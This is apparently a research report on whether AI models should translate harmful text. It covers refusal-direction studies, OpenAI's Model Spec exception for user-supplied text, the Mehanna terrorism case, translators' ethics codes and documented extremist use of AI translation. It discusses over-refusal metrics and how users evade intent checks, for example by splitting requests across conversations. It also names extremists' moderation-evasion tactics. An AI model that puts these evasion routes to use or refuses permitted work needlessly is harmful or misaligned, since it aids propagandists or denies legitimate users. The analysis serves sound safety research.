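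The group of harmful requests also includes translations. The researchers list 34 refused translations in it and 28 in the over-refusal group, although they define over-refusal as any refused translation. The five rows for harmful refusals add up to 104 prompts, but the paper gives a total of 75. If about a third of the examples behind *h* are translations, then *h* is not purely a direction for refusing direct requests, and the comparison with *v* probably understates the difference between the two kinds of refusal.

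The difference in prompt sources could make the two kinds of refusal look more distinct than they are. The rephrasing prompts came from a collection of openly harmful instructions, while the translation prompts came from collections of ordinary requests and of safe questions that sound dangerous. A classifier could tell the two kinds of refusal apart perfectly from the first layer onward, before the model had done much processing, and the researchers suspect that it was detecting differences in wording. Some of the distance between *h* and *v* may likewise reflect subject matter.

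The study also translated only from English. Wang and colleagues cover more languages, though only for direct requests. They found that the directions for refusal run nearly parallel across languages, so a model does not seem to learn a separate way of refusing in each one. But how well it distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones varies by language. Outside English, the activations for the two often lie closer together, and the signal to refuse is weaker.

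If the same is true of text for translation, Llama should detect less of the abuse in a rare language and refuse fewer posts. But Meta's researchers reported more refusals in such languages. The most likely explanation is that many of the extra refusals were failures to understand the post or false alarms by the detector.

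## OpenAI's rule for translating text the user supplies, and how other developers differ

OpenAI tells its models to translate most kinds of harmful text when the user supplies it, including instructions they would have to refuse to write themselves. The rule appears in the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. An OpenAI model that translates a bomb guide in an experiment may therefore be doing what the company intends, even if the researchers count the reply as a failure.

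### What the rule permits

The version of October 27, 2025 has three categories of content that models should not freely produce.

| Category | Examples | Write it on request | Translate it when the user supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never | Never |
| Restricted | Information hazards, sensitive personal data | No | Yes |
| Sensitive | Erotica, gore | Only in suitable contexts, such as education or medicine | Yes |

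In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the same treatment of prohibited and restricted content in the February 2025 version of the spec.

OpenAI treats disallowed content the same in every language, so a model should refuse a direct request for a bomb recipe in Latvian just as it would in English. OpenAI makes an exception when the user supplies the text and asks the model to translate, paraphrase, summarize, classify, encode or format it, or to correct its grammar. The model may use only what the user has put into the conversation. It may not fill in missing parts, add dangerous details, or clarify or correct instructions meant for harmful use. A title or link is not enough, so the model may not fetch a weapons manual from the web and then translate it.

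These limits are awkward for translation, which often requires choices that the source text does not settle. For example, a German cake recipe may call for "Natron", which means baking soda, although the English word "natron" refers to a mineral. A translator gets this right by knowing something about baking. In an explosives manual, the same kind of choice could count as clarifying dangerous instructions, and the rule includes no test for telling an ordinary translation choice from a clarification. Chu and colleagues found that models' harmful translations came almost entirely from the user's text, but one corrected term would hardly change their five-point score.

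OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who wants to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get some. The model should translate the question, and OpenAI marks the reply "I can't help with that" as a violation. In a second example, the model turns an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. Neither example shows how the rule applies to dangerous instructions or propaganda.

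The exception overrides only OpenAI's policies on restricted or sensitive content. Its other policies still apply, including one that requires a model to refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would otherwise provide the same information. For example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter if that is all the user asks, but refuse if the user asks for help building the bomb and wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives. By the same logic, it should refuse to translate a manual for someone who says they intend to use it for an illicit purpose.

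However, OpenAI also tells models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to comply. When the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, models should normally assume good intent. A user with bad intentions can get past this safeguard by not mentioning them.

### Later versions and actual behavior

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec at least twice. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* announced principles for users under 18. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized the guidance around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found no change to the red-line principles, the company's commitments on the most serious harms. He judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.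 OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have reversed the translation rule, but the wording may have changed.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists minimizing harm as one of the five values, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. This value is in tension with a rule based on what the user already has, because when someone asks for propaganda in several languages, the most foreseeable consequences are for other people.

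The rule describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they do not always follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' published rules, reports significant gaps. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and says it is usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave.

OpenAI's tests are too coarse to show how often its models follow the translation rule. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72 percent of test prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent. The 596 prompts cover 225 separate points, fewer than three prompts for each, and mostly describe simple, everyday situations. Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for translation.

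In Chu and colleagues' translation tests with outside filters, GPT-5.2 translated more of the hateful texts than GPT-4 Turbo did. GPT-4 Turbo came out in April 2024, a month before OpenAI first published a Model Spec, while GPT-5.2 came out after the exception was in place. OpenAI could have trained its newer models to follow the rule, which would explain the difference, but much else changed between the two models.

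### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Under OpenAI's approach, the model mainly has to establish where a text came from and what category it falls into. A model that relies more on judgment could give more weight to who is likely to want the translation and why. It might distinguish a victim from a propagandist more often, but users would find its decisions harder to predict.

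OpenAI defends detailed rules by arguing that a model sees only the current conversation and rarely knows what a user intends or what will happen to the output, so it is better to make many of these decisions in advance. The company also argues that a published rule lets outsiders tell whether a surprising reply is a mistake or a policy. Without OpenAI's translation rule, for instance, GPT-5.2's results would look like a failure of safety training.

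OpenAI's Model Spec gives its translation rule the highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. Google lets developers adjust the filter in its Gemini interface, but the comparison is loose because that filter works separately from what Gemini itself has learned to refuse.

The Meta researchers who translated abusive posts treated Llama's refusals as a defect, but Meta's Llama 3 8B was the strictest model that Chu and colleagues tested.

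### The same translation counted as success and failure

Chu and colleagues count a harmful translation as a failure by the model, and Jan and colleagues call it a successful attack. Maskey and colleagues instead classify a refusal to translate as an over-refusal. OpenAI's rule matches the view of Maskey and colleagues for most harmful text.

The invented model from the beginning of this report translated 130 of 200 harmful texts. If a classifier flagged every translation, Chu's method would give the model a harmful response rate of 65 percent. By Maskey's definition, the same replies give it an over-refusal rate of 35 percent. Training the model to translate 20 more of the texts would worsen its score by 10 percentage points on Chu's measure and improve it by 10 on Maskey's.

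Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test texts, since Chu and colleagues used severe texts and Maskey and colleagues used mostly harmless ones. A model could satisfy both groups by translating Maskey's texts and refusing Chu's. But the groups would still disagree about a vicious letter that its recipient needs to understand, because the text is severe and the recipient has a right to read it.

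OpenAI's rule also distinguishes between tasks that Chu and colleagues score the same way. Of their nine tasks, the exception clearly covers translating and summarizing. It does not cover extending a harmful text or suggesting ways to spread it, so OpenAI and Chu and colleagues would both object to a harmful reply on those tasks. Polishing is borderline, since a model may correct a user's grammar but may not refine dangerous details.

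### How much harm a translation adds

OpenAI gives three reasons for the exception. A user who already has access to a text gains little from a transformed version, many simpler tools can translate it, and there are legitimate uses such as content moderation. The company also says it may block particular requests or monitor for unusual activity, because the model itself often has too little context to detect misuse.

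Many people have good reasons to need harmful text translated. Victims want to know what someone has threatened to do to them, journalists and investigators read extremist material for work, and moderators have to understand a post before they can remove it. If a model cannot distinguish these users from malicious ones, it can avoid helping the malicious ones only by refusing everyone.

The argument for refusing is that a translation can make a manual usable to someone who could not read the original, or bring propaganda to new readers. And if the requester's identity is unknown, there is no basis for assuming that they are a journalist.

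OpenAI does not always allow a translation just because the user already has the text. The model must refuse to translate sexual content involving minors, even when the user supplies it. OpenAI has accepted that this rule also blocks legitimate users, such as child-protection investigators who may need to read the text.

A simple inequality shows what the two sides disagree about. On average, translating does more good than harm if

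*p × g × H < (1 − p) × B*

where *p* is the share of requesters who intend harm, *g* is how much the chatbot's translation raises the chance that one of them succeeds, *H* is the size of the harm, and *B* is the benefit to a legitimate requester. Both *g* and *B* measure the difference from the best available alternative.

Suppose that one requester in 1,000 is malicious and that a translation raises that person's chance of success by one percentage point. Translating is then worthwhile if the harm from a success is less than about 100,000 times the benefit to a legitimate user. If the translation raises the chance by only a hundredth of a point, the limit is about 10 million times the benefit. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a rule that suits threatening letters may not suit manuals for weapons that could kill thousands of people.

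The availability of other tools supports translation only if the chatbot's advantage over them matters more to legitimate users than to malicious ones. If Google Translate is nearly as good as the chatbot, *g* in the inequality is small, and refusing prevents little harm. But *B* is small too, because the victim and the journalist can also use Google Translate.

### A threatening letter

Suppose a woman receives a threatening letter in Polish, which she cannot read, and pastes it into ChatGPT. The case for translating it is strong because she would learn of a possible danger. The claim that she already has access to the content is wrong in the sense that matters to her, since she does not know what the letter contains.

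The model should translate the letter exactly, because the woman could misjudge the danger if it softened a threat or left out a date. It should probably translate any slurs too. OpenAI forbids hateful content about protected groups but allows it from an objective point of view in analytical or educational contexts, and translating abuse for its target seems close enough to that. OpenAI also wants models to try to prevent imminent harm, so if the letter suggests that the writer is on the way, the model should tell the woman to call the emergency services.

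Suppose the sender wrote the letter in English and asks for a Polish version. He learns nothing from a translation of his own text, so OpenAI's main reason applies fully to him. It applies less well to the woman, although her claim to a translation is much stronger. The model must refuse if he reveals what the letter is for. If he pastes it without comment, the model has to rely on the text and any other clues in the conversation.

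The direction of a translation is one clue to the user's purpose, since people usually translate into their own language to read something and out of it to write to someone else. A model could treat a threat more cautiously when a user wants it in a language other than the one they are writing in. But this would sometimes fail victims, such as an English speaker in Warsaw who needs a Polish version of a threat to show the police.

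### A recruitment pamphlet in five languages

A user might paste in an English pamphlet that urges young people to join a violent extremist group and ask for translations into five other languages. The user can already read the original, so the translations give them no new information. Any harm depends on readers who could not have understood the English, and OpenAI's argument about access does not cover them.

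In one of OpenAI's examples, the model must refuse to write a new pamphlet persuading young people to join ISIS, even with a disclaimer. OpenAI is less clear about translating an existing pamphlet. The exception covers sensitive content, but OpenAI defines that category with examples of erotica and gore, not extremism. The rule on extremism does resemble the rules for sensitive content, because it permits factual or critical discussion in contexts such as news reporting and education. The model may translate the pamphlet if extremist propaganda counts as sensitive content; otherwise, the ban on aiding violent extremist agendas still applies.

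The better reading seems to be that the model should refuse this request. OpenAI tells models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict, and both the exception and the extremism rule are at that level. The same reasoning would stop a model from translating a single foreign pamphlet into English for a journalist, unless that counts as reporting or analysis, which it probably should. OpenAI lets a model quote a line of antisemitic propaganda to explain why it is harmful, provided the model clearly labels it. A translation with a similar label would give a journalist what they need and be less convenient to distribute.

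Asking for the pamphlet in five languages suggests an intention to distribute it, since hardly anyone needs that many to read it. But a safety team might also want the same text in several languages, as Astroware AI did when it trained its classifier. A propagandist can also hide the number of languages by asking for each translation in a separate conversation. The model might then treat them as unrelated requests, and OpenAI would have to rely on its separate monitoring for unusual activity.

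### A foreign-language weapons manual

A user who cannot read Russian pastes in a Russian manual for making a weapon and asks for an English translation. This user gains knowledge from the translation, unlike the propagandist, and could use it to harm other people, unlike the woman with the letter. The claim that the user already has the content is weakest here, because before the translation they may have had only text they couldn't read.

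The October 2025 rule nevertheless appears to allow the translation. Detailed steps for making weapons are an information hazard, which makes them restricted content, and models may translate restricted content that the user supplies. OpenAI lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among its information hazards, and the exception for translation does not exclude them.

This is hard to reconcile with one of OpenAI's red-line principles, that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI states this principle in an overview written mainly for human readers, whereas the exception is a direct instruction to the model. In its account of how it writes the document, OpenAI says that the opening statement of goals, which include preventing serious harm, should help resolve ambiguities. That favors refusing to translate a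 nuclear manual, but a model that followed the exception literally would translate it. Chu's experiments did not cover weapons, so they do not show which reading OpenAI's models follow.

For less destructive weapons, the case for the rule depends mostly on what other translation tools can do. If a dedicated translation engine produces an equally usable English manual, refusing does little good. The limits on adding material are meant to keep the chatbot's help close to what such an engine provides. After translating the manual, the chatbot should not explain an unclear step or suggest a substitute for a missing chemical, even though the user supplied the original instructions. If the Russian text gives the wrong quantity, the chatbot should leave the mistake in the English.

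## The prosecution of Tarek Mehanna and the duties of human translators

Chu and colleagues argue that a language model should refuse to process harmful text because a conscientious person would. They cite the conviction of Tarek Mehanna, an American who translated al-Qaeda propaganda into English, and a professional code that they say requires translators to refuse harmful text. Neither example supports their argument as strongly as they suggest. An appeals court upheld Mehanna's terrorism convictions on the basis of his trip to Yemen and did not decide whether his translations were a crime. The code has no rule about refusing particular kinds of text.

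### What Mehanna translated

In February 2004 Mehanna, who was 21 and lived with his parents near Boston, flew to the Middle East with two friends. One soon turned back. Mehanna and the other spent a week in Yemen looking for a terrorist training camp, according to the First Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Tarek Mehanna* (2013). Their contact told them the camps had closed after the September 11 attacks, and Mehanna went home. He maintained he had gone to Yemen to study.

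In 2005 Mehanna began translating Arabic material into English for At-Tibyan Publications, a password-protected website for al-Qaeda sympathizers. The fullest account of this work is the prosecution's, in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed at the Supreme Court in July 2014. The brief says that al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq had asked At-Tibyan to translate its online magazine and other material. A site administrator sent Mehanna a video of the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri and told him that al-Qaeda wanted it translated. Mehanna later suggested improvements to the video. He also translated a video, not yet released by al-Qaeda, that urged viewers to join the fighting in Iraq.

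Mehanna could read the originals, so the translations were meant for other people, as they are when a user wants a recruitment pamphlet in five languages. He does not seem to have thought of himself as a member of al-Qaeda. When a colleague told him that someone had called their group the "media wing" of al-Qaeda in Iraq, he replied that they did not deserve the title but might be lucky enough to clean its toilets.

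### The charges and the sentence

Prosecutors brought seven charges, three of them for material support. Under American law, material support includes money, weapons, training and services, and the prosecutors argued that translation was a service. One statute makes it a crime to give such support to a foreign terrorist organization while knowing of its connection to terrorism. Another makes it a crime to give support knowing or intending that it will be used for certain violent crimes.

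| Charge | Conduct it rested on | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to support al-Qaeda | Yemen trip or translations | 180 months |
| Conspiracy to support a plot to kill people abroad | Yemen trip or translations | 180 months |
| Providing or attempting to provide that support | Yemen trip or translations | 180 months |
| Conspiracy to kill people abroad | Yemen trip | 210 months |
| False statements to the FBI (three charges) | Lies about the trip and about a friend in Somalia | 60 months each |

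The trial lasted 37 days. In December 2011, after ten hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Mehanna on every charge, according to the Department of Justice's *Sudbury Man Convicted on Terrorism-Related Charges* (2011). In April 2012, Judge George O'Toole sentenced him to 17 and a half years in prison and seven years of supervised release. Mehanna told the judge that he had "never plotted to kill Americans", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US man gets 17 years in prison for aiding al-Qaida*.

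Mehanna's prison terms run at the same time, so the total equals the longest, which he received for a charge that did not involve the translations. A person convicted only of translating for al-Qaeda could still face a long sentence, since Mehanna received the maximum of 180 months on each material-support charge.

### Independent advocacy and coordinated work

Mehanna's main defense was that the First Amendment protected the translations as free speech. Under the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, speech can be material support if the speaker coordinates it with a group they know to be a terrorist organization, or produces it at the group's direction. Independent advocacy is not material support, even if it advances the group's goals.

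Judge O'Toole explained this distinction to the jury. Under his instruction, someone who finds an al-Qaeda video online and translates it on their own initiative does not break the law on material support, but someone who translates it at al-Qaeda's request may, even if the two English versions are identical.

On appeal, Mehanna's lawyers objected that the judge had not defined "coordination" and had told the jurors not to worry about the First Amendment. They also argued that the judge should have required a direct connection between Mehanna and al-Qaeda. The appeals judges rejected all three objections in November 2013. They held that the jury instruction already contained the constitutional limit and that the law does not require a direct connection.

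The judges did not decide whether Mehanna had coordinated his work with al-Qaeda, because they considered the evidence about his trip to Yemen ample. The jury had returned a general verdict, which does not show whether the jurors relied on the trip, the translations or both. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Griffin v. United States*, such a verdict stands if the evidence supports one of the prosecution's theories, even if the evidence for another is too weak. A legal error in the jury instructions could have changed this, but the judges had found none.

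In a footnote, the appeals court summarized the government's argument that the jury was "highly likely" to have relied on Mehanna's trip to Yemen, and added that it did not need to decide the point. The government's lawyers later overstated the ruling by telling the Supreme Court that the appeals court had itself recognized this. The argument is reasonable, because the jurors could not have convicted Mehanna of conspiring to kill people abroad if they had believed that he went to Yemen to study. But they may also have relied on the translations.

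Marty Lederman, writing for Just Security, concluded that the court had kept the case from becoming the important free-speech precedent that many expected. Margulies (2013), in *The First Circuit and the First Amendment*, saw more guidance in the ruling. The court did approve a legal test that other trial judges can use, but the ruling gives no example of the test applied to a translator. It is therefore poor evidence for Chu and colleagues' conclusion that handling harmful material within a legitimate task can itself bring criminal liability.

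### The critics and the government's reply

Pochon's *Applying the Holder standard to speech that provides material support to terrorism* recounts that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned of the consequences for ordinary people, including writers, if the verdict against Mehanna stood. Nancy Murray of the ACLU wrote in the Boston Globe that no evidence presented in court had linked Mehanna directly to a terrorist group (quoted in Worthington, 2012). A group of scholars, publishers and translators who work on Islam and the Middle East also filed a brief in the appeal.

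The government replied that people cannot escape criminal liability by acting through an intermediary. Its lawyers argued that Mehanna knew At-Tibyan translated at al-Qaeda's request, so he was providing a service to al-Qaeda even if he dealt only with the website. This answers Murray's point about a direct link if the messages from the administrator were genuine and accurate. Mehanna's lawyers had challenged the use of messages from his At-Tibyan colleagues as evidence. The appeals court did not settle that dispute either, because the messages mattered only to the translation theory.

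Mehanna's lawyers also argued that the translation theory let prosecutors put a mass of inflammatory material before the jury that had nothing to do with Yemen. The jury saw or heard about more than 30 propaganda clips, and a witness described a video celebrating a beheading. The appeals judges called it "fairly debatable" whether this was too much, but deferred to the trial judge because the material also bore on Mehanna's motives for going to Yemen. They gave no weight to the government's claim that his crimes were "ideological", which would have made his beliefs and reading part of the offense, and said that the claim smacked of overreaching.

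The judges also considered it irrelevant whether the videos had recruited anyone. The defense had wanted an expert to testify about this, but the court held that a translator's criminal intent does not depend on whether the propaganda succeeds. A translator who coordinates with al-Qaeda can therefore be guilty of material support regardless of how much the translation adds, even if a better one is already available.

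The Supreme Court declined to hear Mehanna's case in 2014. According to WBUR's *Mass. Man Mehanna Appeals Terror Conviction* (2015), his lawyer then asked the trial court to vacate the sentence, this time arguing that prosecutors had withheld information about a key witness.

### A translator convicted in Vienna

An Austrian case from 2008 concerned translation more directly. A jury in Vienna convicted Mohamed M., 22, over a video that threatened attacks on Austria and Germany if they kept their soldiers in Afghanistan, and convicted his wife, Mona S., of helping him. The Jerusalem Post's *Husband, wife found guilty of threatening terror attacks in Austria, Germany* reports that her help consisted mostly of translating Arabic texts into German. She was sentenced to 22 months and he was sentenced to four years.

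Both admitted belonging to the Global Islamic Media Front, the internet group that produced the video, according to DW's *Terror Ties*. Their lawyer denied that the group had ties to al-Qaeda and said they would appeal. Mona S. mainly translated, but she also belonged to the group and was married to the man who made the threats. The Austrian prosecutors, like Mehanna's, did not have to argue that a stranger who translated the same texts would be a criminal.

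### What translators' codes require

Chu and colleagues write that the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters (IAPTI) requires its members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, the law or the profession, and they give weapon production as an example. IAPTI's *Code of Ethics* does not mention weapons, but it prohibits members from taking part in "practices that might favor actions which are detrimental" to those three things.

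The clause concerns the actions that a translation might help bring about. It could certainly cover a translator who prepares a bomb manual for someone planning an attack, but not one who translates the same manual for a prosecutor. Chu and colleagues also expect a conscientious person to stop work and report harmful material. IAPTI's code includes no such duty for clients' texts and requires members to keep them confidential unless the client agrees to disclosure or circumstances make it unavoidable.

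The South African Translators' Institute's *Code of Ethics* comes closer to what Chu and colleagues describe. The institute's members promise to turn down any job they believe has an unlawful or dishonest purpose or goes against the public interest. This is an explicit duty to refuse, but it too depends mainly on the purpose of the work.

Many codes of ethics do not require translators to refuse harmful texts. The American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibility* (2023) lists seven duties, including confidentiality and conveying meaning accurately, but refusing harmful texts is not among them. In Quebec, certified translators may not abandon a job without fair and reasonable grounds. The Québec Official Publisher's *Code of Ethics* (2025) counts a client's attempt to draw them into illegal or immoral acts as one of those grounds, so they may stop but are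 not required to.

*Moral ambiguity* (McDonough Dolmaya, 2011) compared 17 codes from translators' organizations and found only two principles in all of them, confidentiality and competence. Five prohibited work for illegal, immoral or similar purposes, and two required members to report it. One of the five belonged to the UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, whose current *Code of Professional Conduct*, in force since October 2025, no longer contains such a prohibition. The institute explains elsewhere that its code does not repeat legal obligations, so the omission would not protect a member who knowingly helped a terrorist group.

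A rule against translating harmful texts would also stop much legitimate work. The judges in Mehanna's appeal quote an English translation of Osama bin Laden. Intelligence services, historians and news organizations also depend on such translations, and they need even the most repellent passages translated accurately. Some translators' codes require this accuracy. Australia's, as quoted by McDonough Dolmaya, requires translators to convey even obvious untruths unaltered.

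Lawful work can trouble a translator too. McDonough Dolmaya discusses the language professionals who worked at the Guantánamo Bay detention camp, where the government had curtailed the detainees' rights. A ban on illegal work would not have covered their work. The Irish association's code advises members to decline anything that offends their moral or personal beliefs, but this leaves the decision to each translator, and two conscientious translators may well disagree.

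### How far the comparison with a chatbot holds

A human translator usually knows more than a chatbot about who wants a text and why. Mehanna knew which website would publish his work and, according to the government, that al-Qaeda had requested it. A commercial translator has a client's name, a billing address and perhaps a history of earlier jobs. A model given the same Zawahiri speech with the instruction "Translate this into English" could not tell whether the user was a propagandist or a reporter.

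However, translators do not necessarily investigate a client's motives. McDonough Dolmaya found only one code that discusses whether they should ask. That code, from an association in Guatemala, does not require them to ask, and requires them to refuse only if they know for certain that the purpose is dishonest. A translator who never asks can therefore always say that they did not know. OpenAI's rules on a user's intent work in much the same way, so McDonough Dolmaya's objection to the translators' codes applies to OpenAI's rules too.

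Liability differs more sharply, and the criminal law gives a developer much less reason to refuse than it gives a translator. A translator who knowingly works for a terrorist group risks prison, which is a strong reason to refuse doubtful jobs whatever their professional code requires. A model cannot go to prison, and its developer would probably not be guilty of material support, since both statutes require knowledge and a company rarely knows about one user's contacts with a terrorist group. Someone like Mehanna who used a chatbot to fulfil al-Qaeda's request would still be providing the service, because using an intermediary is no defense.

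A chatbot can also receive far more requests than a human translator. Suppose that one translation request in 100,000 comes from someone planning violence. A translator who accepts 300 jobs a year would receive such a request about once in 333 years, while a chatbot with a million translation requests a day would receive ten daily. If each wrongly refused one legitimate request in 100, the translator would turn away three clients a year and the chatbot about 10,000 people a day. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer needs a general policy while a translator can rely on judgment. The translator's three clients can also try a colleague, who may decide differently, but everyone who uses the same model faces much the same policy.

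Scale is also the best argument for stricter models. At-Tibyan needed a team who knew Arabic and English and were willing to work for al-Qaeda's cause. Each person it approached could have refused, argued or gone to the police, and several of Mehanna's former associates eventually testified against him. A group that translates with a chatbot doesn't have to recruit or trust human translators.

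## Extremist groups that translate propaganda with AI

Islamic State supporters and neo-Nazi networks have used AI to produce English versions of propaganda. The two best-documented cases involve speech software, which turns a recording into text or into speech in another language. Neither involves a chatbot or instructions for an attack. Researchers have counted views of some of this material, but nobody seems to have measured whether AI made the groups' translations faster, better or available in more languages.

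### Volunteer translators and media wings

Many groups still rely on human volunteers, as al-Qaeda did when Tarek Mehanna and others translated its videos. In late 2025, The Media Line's *Why Are Jihadist Manuals Continuing To Reach Europe?* described volunteer networks and semi-official "translation hubs" that find jihadist material, subtitle it and repackage it for new audiences. One of them, whose name means "Knights of Translation", specializes in multilingual versions.

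Al-Qaeda is more centralized than Islamic State. Daniele Garofalo, a terrorism researcher, told The Media Line that al-Qaeda still relies largely on a media wing that publishes in English and Arabic. Apart from the editorials in its weekly newspaper, much of Islamic State's content now comes from supporters who hardly coordinate with each other, so they don't need anyone's approval to try a new translation tool.

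Garofalo recommends that authorities identify and block the accounts that adapt propaganda for local audiences, because each translator multiplies the reach of the original. AI could make this tactic less effective, because a group that might need weeks to replace a skilled translator could use software instead and would need only someone to post the result. Blocking the accounts would still disrupt distribution, since they also spread the propaganda.

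The Media Line does not mention AI or say how much the volunteers already relied on Google Translate and similar engines. Free engines were available long before chatbots, so a fair test of a new AI tool would compare volunteers who use it with volunteers who have only those engines.

### An Islamic State editorial with English subtitles

The clearest jihadist case dates from May 6, 2025, when a supporter shared a video in a chat room for Islamic State sympathizers (Bolpagni, 2025, *AI-powered Translation*). The video was a new version of one from a series of more than 70 in which a narrator reads the newspaper's editorials aloud in Arabic. The producer of the new version used Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, to turn the Arabic audio into English subtitles.

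The evidence that AI did the translation is the producer's comment accompanying the video, which named the tool. The video carried no logo, and Bolpagni could not identify the producer or link it to an established media outlet. This looks like one person's experiment, and it does not show that Islamic State has adopted the method.

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. It can transcribe nearly 100 languages and translate them into English, and anyone can download it for free. A user who runs it on their own computer sends nothing to OpenAI, so the company cannot see the recording or block the translation. Whisper also lacks a chatbot's safety training, so it does not refuse recordings because of what is said in them.

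More than 10,800 people used the chat room. That is an upper limit on the video's immediate audience, since many of them may never have opened it. Most were presumably sympathizers already. Another supporter replied the same day, praising the translation and welcoming the use of AI to spread the group's content. Bolpagni warns that similar videos could easily move to mainstream social media, but does not report that this one did.

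English subtitles may also make a video easier for platforms to detect. Bolpagni found that platforms are less likely to remove Islamic State material in Arabic than in English, partly because they have too few Arabic-speaking moderators. A translation reaches more readers, including moderators and people who might report the video. The producer's method reduces this risk somewhat because it leaves the soundtrack in Arabic, so software that examines only the audio would find no English.

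A September 2025 article from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), which also published Bolpagni's account, lists "re-packaging or translation" of material from the same newspaper among clear-cut cases of AI use. Both articles may be about the same video, so they are not necessarily evidence of two cases.

### Hitler's speeches in English

The far-right example reached a much larger audience. Daria Alexe reports for GNET that extremists have been making English versions of Adolf Hitler's speeches since January 2024, most notably with a voice-cloning service from ElevenLabs. A user uploads a short archive recording in German and within minutes receives an English version that keeps Hitler's rhythm and tone. The clips usually last no more than 30 seconds. Their makers add music popular with young people and leave out swastikas and other symbols that moderation software would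 recognize.

The makers of one widely shared video wrote in its description that they had used the AI tool ElevenLabs, according to WIRED. Other cases are less certain. Richards (2024), in *Hitler speeches that appear to be AI-generated are getting millions of views*, describes the clips only as seemingly AI-generated. Hitler gave these speeches in German, so a recording of his voice in fluent English must be synthetic or an impersonation. But listeners can't tell from the voice alone whether software also translated the words, since a user could have used a cloned voice to read an existing English text.

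The makers of the Hitler video that WIRED covered may not have been neo-Nazis. The same account had posted AI-translated videos of Osama bin Laden, Joseph Stalin and Hideki Tojo, which a history channel or someone chasing views might also post. Others then took clips from the Hitler video and spread them among his admirers. If a service had asked the makers about their intentions, they might have given an honest and harmless answer.

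Most of the audience figures come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British nonprofit that studies extremism. News outlets have reported them differently.

| Views | What the figure covers | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | Content glorifying or excusing Hitler or translating his speeches, on three platforms | From August 13, 2024 until ISD's report that fall | The Washington Post |
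| Over 50 million | English versions of Hitler's speeches, on four platforms | 2024 | ForkLog |
| Over 11.2 million | 11 posts | One week | ForkLog |
| Nearly 8 million | One video with English audio from a 1935 speech | Since February 2024 | GNET |

The two totals are compatible because the larger one covers a longer period and an extra platform, but it is less clear which posts they count. The total in The Washington Post's *The far right is using AI to sell Hitler* (2024) includes posts that praise Hitler without translating anything, but ForkLog's *Far-Right Groups Employ AI to Promote Hitler* attributes all 50 million views to the English speeches. If ISD used the same broad category for both totals, the AI translations drew fewer views than ForkLog suggests. If the 50 million also includes views of the posts in the third row, just 11 posts drew about a fifth of the total.

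Even on a generous reading, these numbers are weak evidence about the effect of translation itself, because English versions of many of Hitler's speeches had been in print for decades. The AI versions were new because they performed the speeches in something like his own voice and were short enough to share. A neo-Nazi quoted by The Washington Post called the result "unmatched" as propaganda. AI therefore gave a large advantage to propagandists who wanted a video, but almost none to those who wanted a text.

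### Reports with less detail

Several other organizations say that extremists translate with AI, or could, but give few details. SITE Intelligence Group, a firm that closely monitors extremists, told reporters that Islamic State had used AI to translate messages quickly into multiple languages. Fortune's account (2025) does not name the languages or the tool. SITE is a credible source, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

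AI-generated speech in several languages is easily mistaken for AI translation. The American broadcaster VOA reported that Islamic State supporters were making news bulletins with AI-generated presenters in multiple languages. In May 2024, the group's affiliate in Afghanistan and Pakistan had one of these presenters report an attack in Pashto. Pashto is widely spoken in both countries, so a member could have written the script in that language. ISD's *Coordinating Through Chaos* (2026) describes supporters who turned written material into audio, created newscasts and recreated dead ideologues in new videos, none of which requires translation.

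International bodies mostly discuss what AI makes possible. *AI helps Islamic State, Al-Qaeda draw women, children into larger radicalised ecosystem* (Nanjappa, 2026) cites the UN's counter-terrorism directorate as saying that generative AI lets groups quickly produce and localize propaganda for men, women, girls and boys. The World Border Security Congress's summary of Europol's findings lists "multilingual messaging" among terrorists' experiments with AI but gives no example. The passage on AI misuse in Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) covers deepfakes, memes, recruitment bots and research for attacks but does not mention translation.

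Some recent statements also rest on old evidence. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, write that terrorists already use language models for automated translation and transcription. They cite a November 2023 report by Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that helps platforms find terrorist content, so their statement doesn't add a new case. The claim is plausible and has probably become truer since that report.

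### Speed, languages and quality

AI almost certainly saves time, since a voice-cloning service does in minutes what would take a translator and a voice actor much longer. But neither Alexe nor Bolpagni compares this with the time volunteers needed before. The saving is also smaller than the software's speed suggests, because translating is only part of the job. In a hypothetical case, if a volunteer spends four hours translating an editorial and two hours checking, subtitling and posting it, instant translation would cut the total from six hours to two.

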